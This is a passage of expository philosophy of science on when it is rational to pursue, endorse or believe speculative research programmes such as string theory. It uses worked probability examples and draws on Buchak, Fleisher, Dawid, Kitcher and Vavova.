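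Laudan proposed that scientists may pursue whichever research tradition has the highest rate of progress, meaning how well its successive theories solve problems over time. A young tradition can do well by this rule even if it has solved few problems in total. von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule with reference to a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. An obvious difficulty is that a tradition's past rate of progress doesn't establish how much its remaining problems matter or how much work they would take to solve.

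Duerr and Fischer instead weigh expected gains against expected costs, an idea they take from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. Before 2012, for example, physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider would teach them a great deal whether or not it found the Higgs boson. Someone who accepted that argument could support the search whether their credence in the particle's existence was high or low.

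### A long shot

Suppose a young physicist is thinking of joining a speculative programme. Her credence in its core claim is 0.05. If the claim is true, her work will be worth 49 to her after subtracting its costs. If it is false, she will lose 1. Her alternative is routine work, which is worth 0. Joining has an expected utility of

0.05 × 49 + 0.95 × (−1) = 1.5,

so she should join if she maximises expected utility. If she has Mary's risk function, *r*(*p*) = *p*², joining is worth

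−1 + 0.05² × 50 = −0.875,

so she should decline. The first physicist should join whenever her credence is above 0.02, and the second only when it is above about 0.14. They have the same evidence and the same values, and they differ only in how much weight they give to a small chance of success.

Both of them should believe that the claim is false, because their credence in its denial is 0.95 and suspending judgment is worth only 0.75 on the scale that Buchak uses for belief. Spending years on a claim one thinks false can still be reasonable, just as oil companies drill exploratory wells that they expect to be dry. The physicist who joins does not need a higher credence, because 0.05 is already enough for her to join.

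This reasoning can justify too much. At a credence of 0.001, a payoff above 999 would make joining worthwhile, so the members of almost any programme could defend it by claiming a large enough payoff. The size of the payoff therefore needs evidence as much as the credence does.

A programme that is hard to test also has a lower expected payoff. Fischer argues that philosophers have concentrated on the promise of theories and neglected the promise of experiments, although a theory can solve empirical problems only if somebody has a method for testing it. Suppose the physicist gets the 49 only if the claim is true *and* someone shows that it is, and otherwise loses 1. If the chance of showing it is *s*, joining is worth 2.5*s* − 1, which is positive only if *s* is above 0.4. So the difficulty of testing a claim can be a reason against working on it, even for someone who doesn't mind a low credence.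 The calculation leaves out by-products, such as new mathematics, that would be valuable whether or not the claim was true.

### Defending a theory without believing it

Researchers who work on a theory usually also defend it in seminars and say in print that it is right. Fleisher says in *Rational Endorsement* that they can do this rationally without believing the theory, and calls the attitude *endorsement*. In Fleisher's example, an entomologist, Ellie, studies a moth with brilliantly coloured wings. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that moths use them to signal to each other. Ellie finds the warning hypothesis more probable, but few people are working on the other one, so she works on that one. She defends it against objections and sometimes asserts it, but outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

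On Fleisher's definition, someone who endorses a claim in a field of research is ready to assert it there, feels obliged to defend it, uses it as a premise, and lets it guide what she studies. She sticks with it despite considerable contrary evidence. She must not know that it is false, and she must aim to help inquiry go well. Since endorsement applies only within the field, Ellie needn't bet on the signalling hypothesis or advise anyone to rely on it.

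Fleisher says that reasons for endorsing a claim are epistemic even when they are not evidence for it. If few people are working on a hypothesis, that doesn't make it more likely to be true, but one more researcher may help the field find out whether it is. Such reasons are hard to separate from ordinary practical ones. If a laboratory is near a good sandwich shop, and well-fed researchers think better, then the shop's location would seem to be an epistemic reason to endorse the laboratory's theory. Fleisher compares this to chess. A player might choose a move because reaching across the board exposes a frightening tattoo that unnerves his opponent. This could help him win, but it isn't a chess reason for the move. Likewise, a reason for endorsing a theory has to serve the field's goals in a way that the field's standards allow.

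This relies heavily on those standards, which differ between fields and which Fleisher doesn't try to define. But it answers Rinard, who holds that there is no epistemic rationality apart from practical rationality, by identifying a motive that is neither evidence nor self-interest. It also explains why the prospect of future knowledge seems to be a bad reason to believe an idea but an acceptable reason to work on it. Roderick Firth imagined an atheist scientist who can get a grant, and so discover many new truths, only by coming to believe in God. Fleisher agrees that the belief would be irrational but thinks the scientist might reasonably endorse God's existence.

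To show that committed advocates are useful, Fleisher cites a dispute among palaeoanthropologists over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores. Some think the skeletons belong to a separate human species, and others think they belong to modern humans with a disease. According to Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, the dispute led both sides to look for new evidence and re-examine old assumptions. Fleisher also cites psychological experiments in which groups that began by disagreeing reasoned better. This is good evidence that disagreement helps, but not that *endorsement* does, because the people who disagreed may simply have believed different things.

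Endorsement can also mislead outsiders. Ellie's colleagues may know that a seminar is a place for advocacy, but a journalist or funder who reads her papers could easily think she is confident in the theory she defends. To avoid misleading them, she has to state her credence in it too.

### What biochemists said about their own theories

Jones's *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* (2003) argues that scientists generally believe the theories they are committed to. ("Doxastic" means having to do with belief.) The argument relies on a difference between beliefs and practical commitments. A lawyer can treat her client as innocent and openly say she does so because it is her job, but nobody can say "I believe this theory only because it will make me famous" without undermining the belief. So if scientists explain their commitments only by the evidence, those commitments look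 like beliefs.

Jones relied mainly on interviews that the sociologists Gilbert and Mulkay had published in 1984, and did not run a new study. Gilbert and Mulkay had talked to biochemists during an unresolved debate in the 1970s about how cells make most of their chemical fuel. Biochemists on both sides explained their own views by pointing to experiments, but said that their opponents were dogmatic, had strong personalities or had invested too much in a theory to give it up. Jones added some anecdotes, including one in which Jonas Salk expressed discomfort about a sociological study of a laboratory at the institute he headed.

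These observations fit Jones's conclusion, but scientists may cite experiments in public just because they are expected to. Jones replied that people in every theoretical field defend their views in the same way, but every such field could share the expectation. Someone who merely endorsed a theory would also point to experiments when defending it. To distinguish belief from endorsement, an interviewer would need to ask the biochemists how likely they thought their theories were, or whether any of them had chosen a side because few others were on it.

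Jones conceded that a full defence would need "far more structured and thorough empirical evidence", allowed that commitment might be purely practical at some stages of research, and made no claim about what scientists *should* do. Ellie's attitude could therefore be both reasonable and rare. If it is rare, the physicist who joined her programme at a credence of 0.05 has reason to worry that she may come to believe its core claim without new evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought it better for scientists to accept theories without believing them, because belief might make them slower to change their minds.

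### Can promise be evidence? The case of string theory

String theory is the best-known programme in this position. According to it, the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, and a single theory describes gravity along with the other forces. Its characteristic effects lie many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of experiments. Some physicists are nevertheless confident in it, and the philosopher Richard Dawid, in a 2013 book on string theory and scientific method, argued that they have three good reasons:

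- Physicists have searched hard for another theory that would do the same job and have found none.
- Earlier theories that physicists in the same tradition trusted on similar grounds went on to pass experimental tests.
- String theory explained things that it was not designed to explain. Physicists first developed it to describe the force inside atomic nuclei, and then found that it included a particle with the properties expected of a carrier of gravity.

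Dawid claims that these considerations raise the probability that string theory is right. If they do, they are evidential reasons, and a person whose credence rises because of them isn't confusing the theory's promise with its truth.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that the first reason can do this. Their theorem is about whether a theory is *empirically adequate*, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations. String theory doesn't predict that physicists will fail to find a rival, so the failure can't support it in the way that a successful prediction would. Instead, the failure suggests that few rivals exist. That makes it more likely that physicists have already found an adequate theory. The theorem has five assumptions:

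1. For someone who knew how many rivals existed, the failure to find one would have no further bearing on whether the theory is adequate.
2. How hard the problem is doesn't depend on how many rivals exist.
3. A larger number of rivals never makes the failure more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of rivals never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
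5. Of the numbers of rivals that have some probability, there are at least two for which the smaller makes both the failure (at some level of difficulty) and the theory's adequacy more likely than the larger does.

Failing to find a rival therefore raises the probability that the theory is adequate. In an example with invented numbers, there is either one rival or nine, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard.

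| Number of rivals | Probability | Chance that the theory is adequate | Chance of finding no rival if the problem is easy | Chance of finding no rival if it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Before the search, the probability that the theory is adequate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Averaged over easy and hard problems, the chance of finding no rival is 0.9 if one rival exists and 0.5 if nine do. The chance of finding none is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The chance of finding none *and* having an adequate theory is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.13. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the theory is adequate is therefore 0.13 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.22.

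The proof works by comparing possible numbers of rivals two at a time. For each pair, it multiplies the probabilities of the two numbers by the difference they make to the theory's adequacy and by the difference they make to the failure. In the example this is

0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.0256.

Under the assumptions, no pair gives a negative result and at least one gives a positive result. The total is the probability that both things happen minus what that probability would be if they were independent.

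The theorem therefore shows that the failure counts in the theory's favour, but not by how much. In the example, the failure mainly raises the probability that the problem is hard, from 0.5 to 0.79. If physicists already knew that the problem was hard, their failure would raise the theory's probability only from 0.18 to 0.19. If they knew that the problem was easy, the theory's probability would rise to 0.37. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may support the theory less than it supports the conclusion that the problem is too hard for present-day science. This seriously limits the argument when it is applied to string theory, because nobody thinks that unifying the forces is easy.

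The result also depends heavily on how many rivals one expected. If the probability of there being only one were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the failure would raise the theory's probability from 0.104 to 0.107. Tushar Menon contends that the argument is significant only if someone chooses those starting probabilities in an implausible way. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities needed are plausible for a successful research field.

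Dawid needs the second reason here. If theories in a tradition keep making correct predictions, that suggests that each had few rivals, and one could start with a similar estimate for the next theory. Dawid and colleagues give the Higgs mechanism as a successful example of this reasoning. From the 1980s, physicists were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find some version of it, because they knew of no other way to explain their data, though they did not especially trust any particular version. But many of the same physicists expected the collider to find the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts, and its first decade of results revealed none. A fair record has to include both cases, and one also has to decide whether string theory is similar enough to the Higgs mechanism, which belonged to a theory that experiments had already tested in many other ways.

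The search for rivals depends on what counts as a rival, which Dawid and colleagues leave to the scientists in the field. Loop quantum gravity, for instance, is a theory of gravity at very small scales that doesn't try to unify the forces. String theorists can say it isn't a rival because it solves a smaller problem, while supporters of loop quantum gravity can say nobody has shown that the larger problem has a solution.

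van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, also objects to the whole approach, arguing that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without empirical evidence. Such a person might refuse to assign any probability to the number of theories nobody has thought of. That refusal is coherent, but anyone who does assign such probabilities and accepts the other assumptions must accept the theorem.

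The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked this way of defending string theory in *Nature* in December 2014. They held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, and warned that abandoning this requirement would damage the standing of science. They also pointed out that physicists may not have found the alternatives yet, and that there may be no need for a single theory of all the forces if gravity is fundamentally different from the others.

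Dawid can accept the point about undiscovered alternatives, since the theorem allows for them and even for a chance that there are infinitely many. The demand for falsifiability concerns which theories count as scientific, so it doesn't settle what credence anyone should have in string theory. But Ellis and Silk were right to resist the suggestion that such arguments could replace tests. Carlo Rovelli, one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, identified part of the trouble in 2016. Philosophers who use probabilities say that something "confirms" a theory if it raises the theory's probability, perhaps by very little, while physicists call a theory confirmed when they mean that one can rely on it. In the example above, the failure to find a rival confirms the theory in the philosophers' sense and leaves it with a probability of 0.22.

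Such a small rise would hardly affect a decision about what to work on. Given the young physicist's payoffs, both she and her risk-avoidant colleague would have had reason to work on a theory with a probability of 0.18. If string theory really is the only theory of its kind, that is a better reason to work on it than to believe it, since anyone who wants to unify the forces has nothing else to develop. It is an equally good reason to look for another theory.

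Some recent philosophical work separates a theory's promise from the support for it. Duerr and Fischer say in a footnote that they don't regard judgments of promise as a form of confirmation like Dawid's. They treat simplicity and explanatory power as reasons for further work, and note that using them as reasons for acceptance is controversial. The two judgments can differ even if a few considerations, such as the absence of rivals, bear on both. Elegance is harder to count as evidence, because someone who cites it needs some reason to think that elegant theories are more often true.

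### Staying with a programme in difficulty

Buchak's account of commitment also gives a defence of people who stick with a programme. Buchak applies it directly to science, where a scientist who devotes her life to a true theory may succeed only by staying committed while the evidence goes back and forth. The conditions for rational commitment affect work and belief differently.

The young physicist deciding whether to work on the programme knows that another group will soon publish a first test of its core claim. She thinks a good result, which would raise her credence from 0.05 to 0.09, is as likely as a bad one, which would lower it to 0.01. If waiting would not reduce her payoff, she should wait and join only after a good result, because that plan is worth 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75, compared with 1.5 for joining now. But if starting late would reduce the payoff of 49 by more than about 5.6, she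 should join at once. So inconclusive evidence and a loss from delay can justify committing to work on a claim that is probably false.

Risk aversion led Mary to commit without waiting at a credence of 0.9, but it has the opposite effect here. The risk-avoidant physicist needs a credence of 0.14 to join, and even a good result would raise hers only to 0.09, so she should stay out.

Believing a speculative programme requires much more than working on it. Buchak's argument for convictions starts with someone whose credence is already high enough for ordinary belief. If a true belief has a value of 1, then at a credence of 0.05, committing to the belief would be better than suspending judgment only if being committed to the truth added more than 14 to that value. So Buchak's argument can support continued belief in an established programme that runs into trouble, but not belief in a new one.

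String theory falls between the two. It is decades old and has its own textbooks and thousands of papers, but it has not passed the tests that usually make an old programme credible. Buchak counts the work that thoughtful people have put into a tradition as a reason to start out confident, but this reason is weaker when their tests have been mathematical. She also suggests that a beginner's only alternative may be scepticism. However, a student of physics can learn string theory while suspending judgment about it. How much a beginner should trust her teachers' confidence is a separate problem. If her credence is 0.22 after allowing for all this, she is in the position of the newcomer, however old the programme is.

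Someone who starts with a high credence also needs to know when to give up the commitment. Besides conclusive counter-evidence, Buchak gives as a ground the discovery that one's original reasons were unsound. *Faith and Traditions* adds that a person may have to give up a conviction if her credence stays middling for too long. In a programme that is hard to test, conclusive counter-evidence may never arrive, so the other two conditions matter more. In such cases it helps to ask, as Ellis and Silk suggested, what observation would persuade you that the theory is wrong and lead you to abandon it.

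String theorists whose confidence rests on the lack of rivals could answer that they would reconsider if someone found one. In the example with one rival or nine, finding a rival would have lowered the probability from 0.18 to about 0.12, which is below the 0.14 that the risk-avoidant physicist needs. She should then stop working on the theory, while her risk-neutral colleague could carry on. People also have reason to stop working on a programme when something better comes along. If a new line of work were worth 2, the young physicist should leave hers, which is worth 1.5, even though her credence in its core claim hadn't changed.

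A community can make leaving harder, for instance by training students so narrowly that they would have to start again elsewhere. In Buchak's model, this lowers the minimum credence at which a member should keep believing. With a bonus of 0.2 for a true conviction, a penalty of 0.5 for leaving would lower that minimum from 0.625 to about 0.21, and with a penalty of 0.75 she should keep believing at any credence above zero.

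It would be absurd if the members of a community could make their beliefs rational by punishing people who leave. Buchak's model partly avoids this result, because the cost of backing out is relevant only to whether to *stay*. In Buchak's words, it "can't make making the commitment rational", so a penalty for leaving gives an outsider no reason to join. But the penalty does seem to justify existing members in staying, so the source of the cost matters. Buchak has in mind the intellectual work of relearning what one had ignored. The loss of a job or friends is a reason to keep quiet or go on working, but evidentialists would say it is the wrong kind of reason for a belief.

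None of these disadvantages affects the member's credence, so an outsider who wants to know how a programme is doing should ask its members what odds they give it, not whether they believe in it.

### Ten chemists

A field has to distribute its members among theories. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked whether it could be good for a minority of scientists to go on backing a theory whose support is below one half. He imagined a history of chemistry, quoted in the essay *Research Motivations and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, in which the phlogiston theory of burning is slightly ahead of Lavoisier's until noon on April 23, 1787. Lavoisier then does an experiment that changes the support to 0.49 for phlogiston and 0.51 for his own theory. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, all of them would change sides that afternoon. Kitcher thought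 a community that wanted to reach the truth in the end should divide its members better than that.

Some simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose ten chemists agree that one theory has a probability of 0.6 and its only rival 0.4. If a theory is true, *n* chemists working on it have an *n* ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of solving their problem, so each extra chemist raises the chance by less than the last. Chemists working on the false theory never solve it.

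| Probability of the two theories | Chemists on each | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 10 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 and 4 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 10 and 0 | 0.792 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 9 and 1 | 0.794 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 8 and 2 | 0.785 |

In the first case the best division is six chemists on one theory and four on the other. Even when one theory has a probability of only 0.05, the field does very slightly better with one chemist working on it, because a tenth chemist would add so little to the other group. But if a problem needed all ten working together, the field should put everyone on the more probable theory.

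Ambition could produce some of this spread. Suppose each chemist wants the best chance of getting the credit, and everyone working on the successful theory has an equal chance of it. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a chemist who joins nine others on the first theory has a 0.05 chance of the credit. If she works alone on the second, her chance is 0.13. Chemists will keep moving to the second theory until about four are working on it. Fleisher agrees that a desire for fame isn't always bad for science. But that desire won't lead a chemist to the theory with a probability of 0.05, since she would have a chance of about 0.017 working on it alone, compared with 0.079 if she stayed with the others. Someone will work on such a theory only if they have Ellie's motives or a funder is willing to pay for a probable failure.

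None of this affects what any of the chemists should believe. The calculation only determines where to send them, assuming that all ten have the same credences. If the one who takes the long shot raised her credence in it to 0.5 because she had been chosen to work on it, she would be making a mistake, and her higher credence would add nothing to what the field already gets from her work. She might find it easier to work hard on a theory she believed in, which is a pragmatic reason for believing it. But if she believed it for that reason, her colleagues would have to discount her opinion, because it would no longer reflect only the evidence.

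## Causes, support and consequences of a belief

Colleagues who discount a chemist's confidence in a theory because someone assigned her to it are judging her belief by its cause. People often do this in disputes about research, and they also argue from how a belief benefits those who hold it. Critics of a speculative field point out that its members' jobs depend on it, while supporters point to the money and talent it attracts. What caused a belief, what supports it and what follows from it are separate questions, as the shipowner's case showed. An answer to one is sometimes evidence about another, but it is difficult to say when.

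### Four mistaken inferences

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake biting its own tail. Rejecting the structure because it came from a dream would be an example of the genetic fallacy. The dream explains why Kekulé thought of a ring, but chemists accept the ring for other reasons, such as the number of different compounds they can make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms. If Kekulé had offered only the dream, his colleagues would have had no reason to think the ring structure either true or false.

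As a young man, Johannes Kepler believed that God had spaced the planets so that the five regular solids, such as the cube, would fit between their orbits. The belief was false, but it was useful because it motivated the work that led to his laws of planetary motion. The usefulness of believing a claim is no evidence that the claim is true. People can easily mistake it for evidence because a theory can also be useful for making correct predictions, which are evidence for the theory. Astronomers' predictions of eclipses are an example.

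Suppose a nutrition scientist believes that milk strengthens bones, and a dairy company funds her laboratory. The funding may not have caused her belief, since the company may have picked her because she had already published that view. In that case she would hold it without the grant. The biochemists in Gilbert and Mulkay's interviews were quick to attribute their opponents' views to influences of this kind.

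In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of other scientists soon published observations of it. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed an essential prism from the apparatus in the dark, but the observers went on reporting the rays. A busy field shows that people think its claims are worth investigating, which is a much weaker judgment than thinking them true. A field made up of people like the young physicist, who had good reason to join a programme at a credence of 0.05, would publish papers and win grants even though every member thought its core claim was probably false.

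### How a benefit can explain a belief

If the nutrition scientist's belief won her the grant, the grant can't have caused the belief, because the belief came first. The same is true of any consequence of a belief. Yet people often explain things by their effects, sometimes correctly. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flying easier. This explanation works because hollow bones helped earlier birds survive and leave offspring with similar bones.

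A benefit can help to explain a belief in two ways, the first of which is anticipation. A scientist may hope for a grant before she forms her opinion, and that hope may lead her to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. The shipowner's wish to avoid an expensive overhaul affected him in much the same way. This is compatible with Kelly's view that nobody can base a belief on its benefits, because the hope biases how the scientist weighs the evidence even though she would never offer it as a reason for her belief.

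The other way is selection, which needs no foresight. The social theorist Jon Elster complained in the 1970s and 1980s that social scientists often explained a practice by its benefits without showing how the benefits could have sustained it. On Elster's account, a benefit to a group explains a practice only if:

1. the practice produces the benefit;
2. the benefit is good for the group;
3. the people who produce the practice don't intend the benefit;
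4. the group doesn't recognise that the practice produces it; and
5. the benefit keeps the practice going, through a chain of causes that runs through the group.

Elster thought that social scientists tended to establish the first two and forget about the last.

Suppose forty young scientists are studying whether milk strengthens bones, and twenty of them think it does. Journals prefer positive results, so these twenty publish more. A funding agency with no opinion about milk renews the grants of whoever publishes most. After ten years, eighteen believers and four doubters still have jobs. Nobody intended this, and perhaps nobody noticed. The belief is common in the field because it helps people stay there, but no individual scientist holds it for that reason, since all eighteen formed their opinion from the evidence before the money made any difference.

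An outsider therefore learns hardly more from eighteen out of twenty-two agreeing now than she would have learned from the original twenty out of forty. But she has no special reason to distrust any one person's reasoning. If the hope of grants had instead changed their minds after they arrived, she should distrust both the head count and the individual opinions.

Selection can also work on ideas. Philosophy Talk's *Gods, Psychology, and Occam's Razor* describes a theory about why people in many cultures believe in gods. On this theory, people remember and retell stories about beings that break only one or two ordinary expectations. A plain cat would not be worth retelling, and a talking mountain that is also an invisible horse would be too confusing to remember. If the theory is right, stories about gods would spread whether or not they were true.

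### When a belief's origin counts against it

So far, the causes of a belief have differed from its support, but often they are the same. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) starts with the belief that a friend's new baby is a boy. Asked why she believes this, a person might say she remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory causes her belief and is also her evidence for it. "You just believe that because of where you went to school" is a complaint because where someone went to school is not evidence for the belief.

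Philosophers call an argument that tries to discredit a belief by explaining it a *debunking argument*. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* gives the usual form, which it takes from the philosopher Guy Kahane:

1. The process that explains our belief in a claim would have led us to believe it whether or not it was true.
2. If we learn that we would believe a claim whether or not it was true, we should give the belief up.
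3. So we should give up this belief.

One example is someone who thinks that sunlight is extremely dangerous and then learns that she has a virus that makes people think so. She should stop relying on the belief, but she should not conclude that sunlight is safe, because the virus would have made her fear it whether or not it was dangerous. Her credence should return to the level her other evidence supports, which may be quite high if she is a dermatologist. This argument against relying on a belief because of its cause fails against Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, because chemists who tested it would probably have dropped it if the tests had gone badly.

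Most influences on belief are less dramatic than a virus. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. (An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean.) Cohen was disturbed to realise that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford.

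One response is that learning what caused a belief shouldn't lower confidence in it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that someone who has good reasons for a belief can consider himself lucky that his upbringing inclined him towards it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that the same reasoning would let people ignore the strongest evidence that their thinking had gone wrong. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should lose confidence in that belief, even though the hypnosis is not a fact about Maine.

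White thinks the worry is really about disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that equally clever people at Harvard disagreed with him, and how he came by his belief adds nothing. Vavova answers that a belief's origin can be worrying even where nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, there would be no dissenters, but anyone who found out would have reason to doubt what the dictator had taught them. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, also argues that information about a belief's origin can by itself lower the belief's justification, for example when a theist learns that her faith is due to a religious upbringing.

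Vavova's main case is an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video and then read data about whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people. You find the data compelling. Later the experimenters email you to say that half of the videos contained hidden images that made viewers read the data that way. They won't tell you which video you saw.

Some invented numbers show what you should do. Suppose that an unaffected reader who found the data compelling should have a credence of 0.9 that pets help, while an affected reader's impression is worthless and should leave her at 0.5. You have an even chance of being either, so your credence should be

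0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Your own reaction may also be a clue. If you found the data compelling, as did every affected reader but only a third of the others, the chance that you saw the hidden images is three in four, and your credence should be 0.6.

You can't dismiss this doubt by reasoning that pets do help, that you believe they do, and that you must therefore have been lucky with your video, because that assumes the very claim in doubt. Vavova's principle is that people should revise their confidence in a claim to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the claim and their arguments for it, to think they are mistaken about it.

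The obvious objection is that every belief has causes unrelated to its truth, so if such causes were enough to discredit a belief, people would have to give up nearly everything they think. White suspects that worries like Cohen's depend on demanding that people have independent grounds for thinking they have reached the truth, and that this demand leads to general scepticism. Vavova agrees that the demand is too strong, and argues that people have to revise a belief only when they have some positive reason to think they have gone wrong. The experimenters, like anyone, could in principle have seen hidden images too, but nothing suggests that they did.

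Cohen has a problem on this test because he considered the two schools equally good, apart from any opinion about the disputed distinction, and at least one of them was turning out students who were wrong about it. He had no independent reason to think that school was Harvard. If he had known that Harvard's professors were charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he could reasonably have supposed that the Harvard students were the ones who had been misled. A physicist is in the same position if her department trains nearly everyone to favour its own approach while an equally good department trains nearly everyone to favour a rival one. Buchak's theory might allow her to keep a conviction, but not a high credence.

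However, the requirement of independence lets people protect a belief by making all their other beliefs depend on it, which they shouldn't be able to do. Vavova considers a version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the analytic–synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge by, so the principle doesn't require him to revise it. Vavova treats this as a case of total doubt, to which the principle doesn't apply. But a member of a sect who bases everything on the founder's word would also be exempt, and so would a researcher who interprets all evidence through a programme's core claim.

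Axtell, in *An inductive risk account of the ethics of belief*, judges believers by the risk that their way of forming or maintaining a belief leads to error, not by how well their present opinions fit together. This standard is harder to evade because an outsider can assess the risk. For instance, a belief that mirrors a known social bias shows a sign of high risk, whatever the believer thinks of it. James said that people have a right to choose their own risk in matters of faith, but Axtell notes that James later wanted them to do so with full awareness of their responsibilities and tolerance of other faiths.

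### Agreement in a field that chose its members

Expert agreement should also be tested by asking whether it would have happened even if the claim were false. Suppose an outsider has a credence of 0.1 in a field's core claim and then learns that nearly all of the field's members accept it. If they had entered the field with open minds, the chance of such agreement might be 95% for a true claim and only 5% for a false one. Her credence should then rise to 0.095 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.68.

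But perhaps the field mostly recruits people who are already convinced. Its members would then be likely to agree whatever the truth was. If agreement is 95% likely if the claim is true and 85% likely if it is false, her new credence should be

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.85) = 0.095 ÷ 0.86,

or about 0.11. She has learned almost nothing.

She would learn more from finding that the members of such a field don't agree. On the same numbers, this finding is 5% likely if the claim is true and 15% likely if it is false, so her credence should fall from 0.1 to about 0.04. It can therefore be worth paying attention when a long-standing member of a field changes her mind.

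Asking people outside the field helps less than it might seem to. Physicists who looked into string theory and then worked on something else are also a selected group, because many of those it persuaded stayed. The best sample would include everyone who studied the arguments before taking a side, whatever they did afterwards. The calculation also applies only to the fact that the field's members agree. They may have good arguments and experiments, which are no weaker because the field recruits people who are already convinced.

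### Beliefs that help make themselves true

The consequences of a belief normally have no bearing on whether it is true, but some beliefs affect the thing they are about. William James wrote in 1882 that believing what one desires is wise in such cases, because the belief is among the "indispensable preliminary conditions of the realization of its object". His example was a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber will probably make it if he is confident, but if he doubts himself he will hesitate, jump badly and fall.

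This benefit differs from the bonus that Buchak attaches to convictions, which arises only if the claim is already true. The climber's confidence makes the claim more likely to be true, and whether his evidence supports the belief depends on how much more likely. The table uses invented numbers for the two climbers and assumes that a belief needs a credence of 0.75. The third case comes from *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (Lee 2024), which adapts it from Roderick Firth.

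| Person | Chance of success without the belief | Chance with the belief | Does the evidence support the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert climber | 0.8 | 0.95 | Yes, either way |
| James's climber | 0.4 | 0.9 | Only if he holds it |
| John Doe | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |

If James's climber believes that he will succeed, he is right to, and if he doesn't, he is right not to. His evidence alone doesn't favour either, much as nothing in Reisner's number machine favours believing 2 over believing −2. An evidentialist could therefore let him choose the belief that will save his life, because it wouldn't go against his evidence. This is easiest for those whom *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* calls "slack" evidentialists, who accept evidence and other reasons connected with truth.

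John Doe has an illness that is usually fatal, and he is deeply convinced that he will recover. Lee supposes that he has a 10% chance of recovery without this conviction and a 30% chance with it. The conviction triples his chances, but even then he is more than twice as likely to die as to recover. So the belief remains unsupported even after its effect on his chances is counted, though holding it may benefit him greatly.

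Lee agrees with evidentialists that the extra 20% is not a reason to *believe* that he will recover, only a reason to bring the belief about. But Lee thinks they still face a conflict. Practical rationality requires John to get himself to believe. Epistemic rationality requires him not to have the belief, and since he can comply only if he doesn't get himself to believe, it also requires him not to do that. Lee argues that evidentialists have no principled way to resolve this conflict.

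An evidentialist can reject the step from belief to action. A partygoer may know that three glasses of wine will give her an absurdly high opinion of her singing. That opinion will be unsupported, but it would be strange to say she has an epistemic duty to stay at home. Evidentialists can say, as they can in the demon case, that John should get himself to believe even though the belief will be irrational. Anyone who disliked that answer in the demon case will dislike it here.

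John may not need the *belief* itself. Perhaps eating well, taking his medicine and seeing his friends are what help him. A person with an accurate credence of 0.3 can do all of that while hoping to recover, and then the two standards wouldn't conflict. Whether hope would be enough is a question for doctors and psychologists.

### Does confidence improve performance?

In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) ran a series of experiments to test both whether people believe that optimism helps and whether it does. They first asked 80 people what the characters in short stories ought to think of their own chances. In one story, Jane had invested in a business whose true chance of success was 65%. When a story stressed that the character needed motivation to work hard, people thought the character should overestimate the chance by about 8 percentage points. When it stressed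 that the character had to make important decisions based on the chance, the average answer was about 2 points too high, which was not significantly different from accurate. So people seem to want accurate credences when deciding what to do and inflated ones when carrying it out, which is a problem because the same person usually has to do both.

The researchers then had 102 people guess the ages of strangers in photographs. After a practice round, the experimenters told a random half that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and told the others 30%. The first group expected to get 66% right and the second 44%. Another 48 people, who knew how the experiment worked and could win a prize for accuracy, predicted how each group would score. Later experiments repeated this with maths problems and with *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search crowded pictures for a man called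 Waldo.

| Test | Score if told they would do well | Score if told they would do badly | What others predicted for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Maths, students in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
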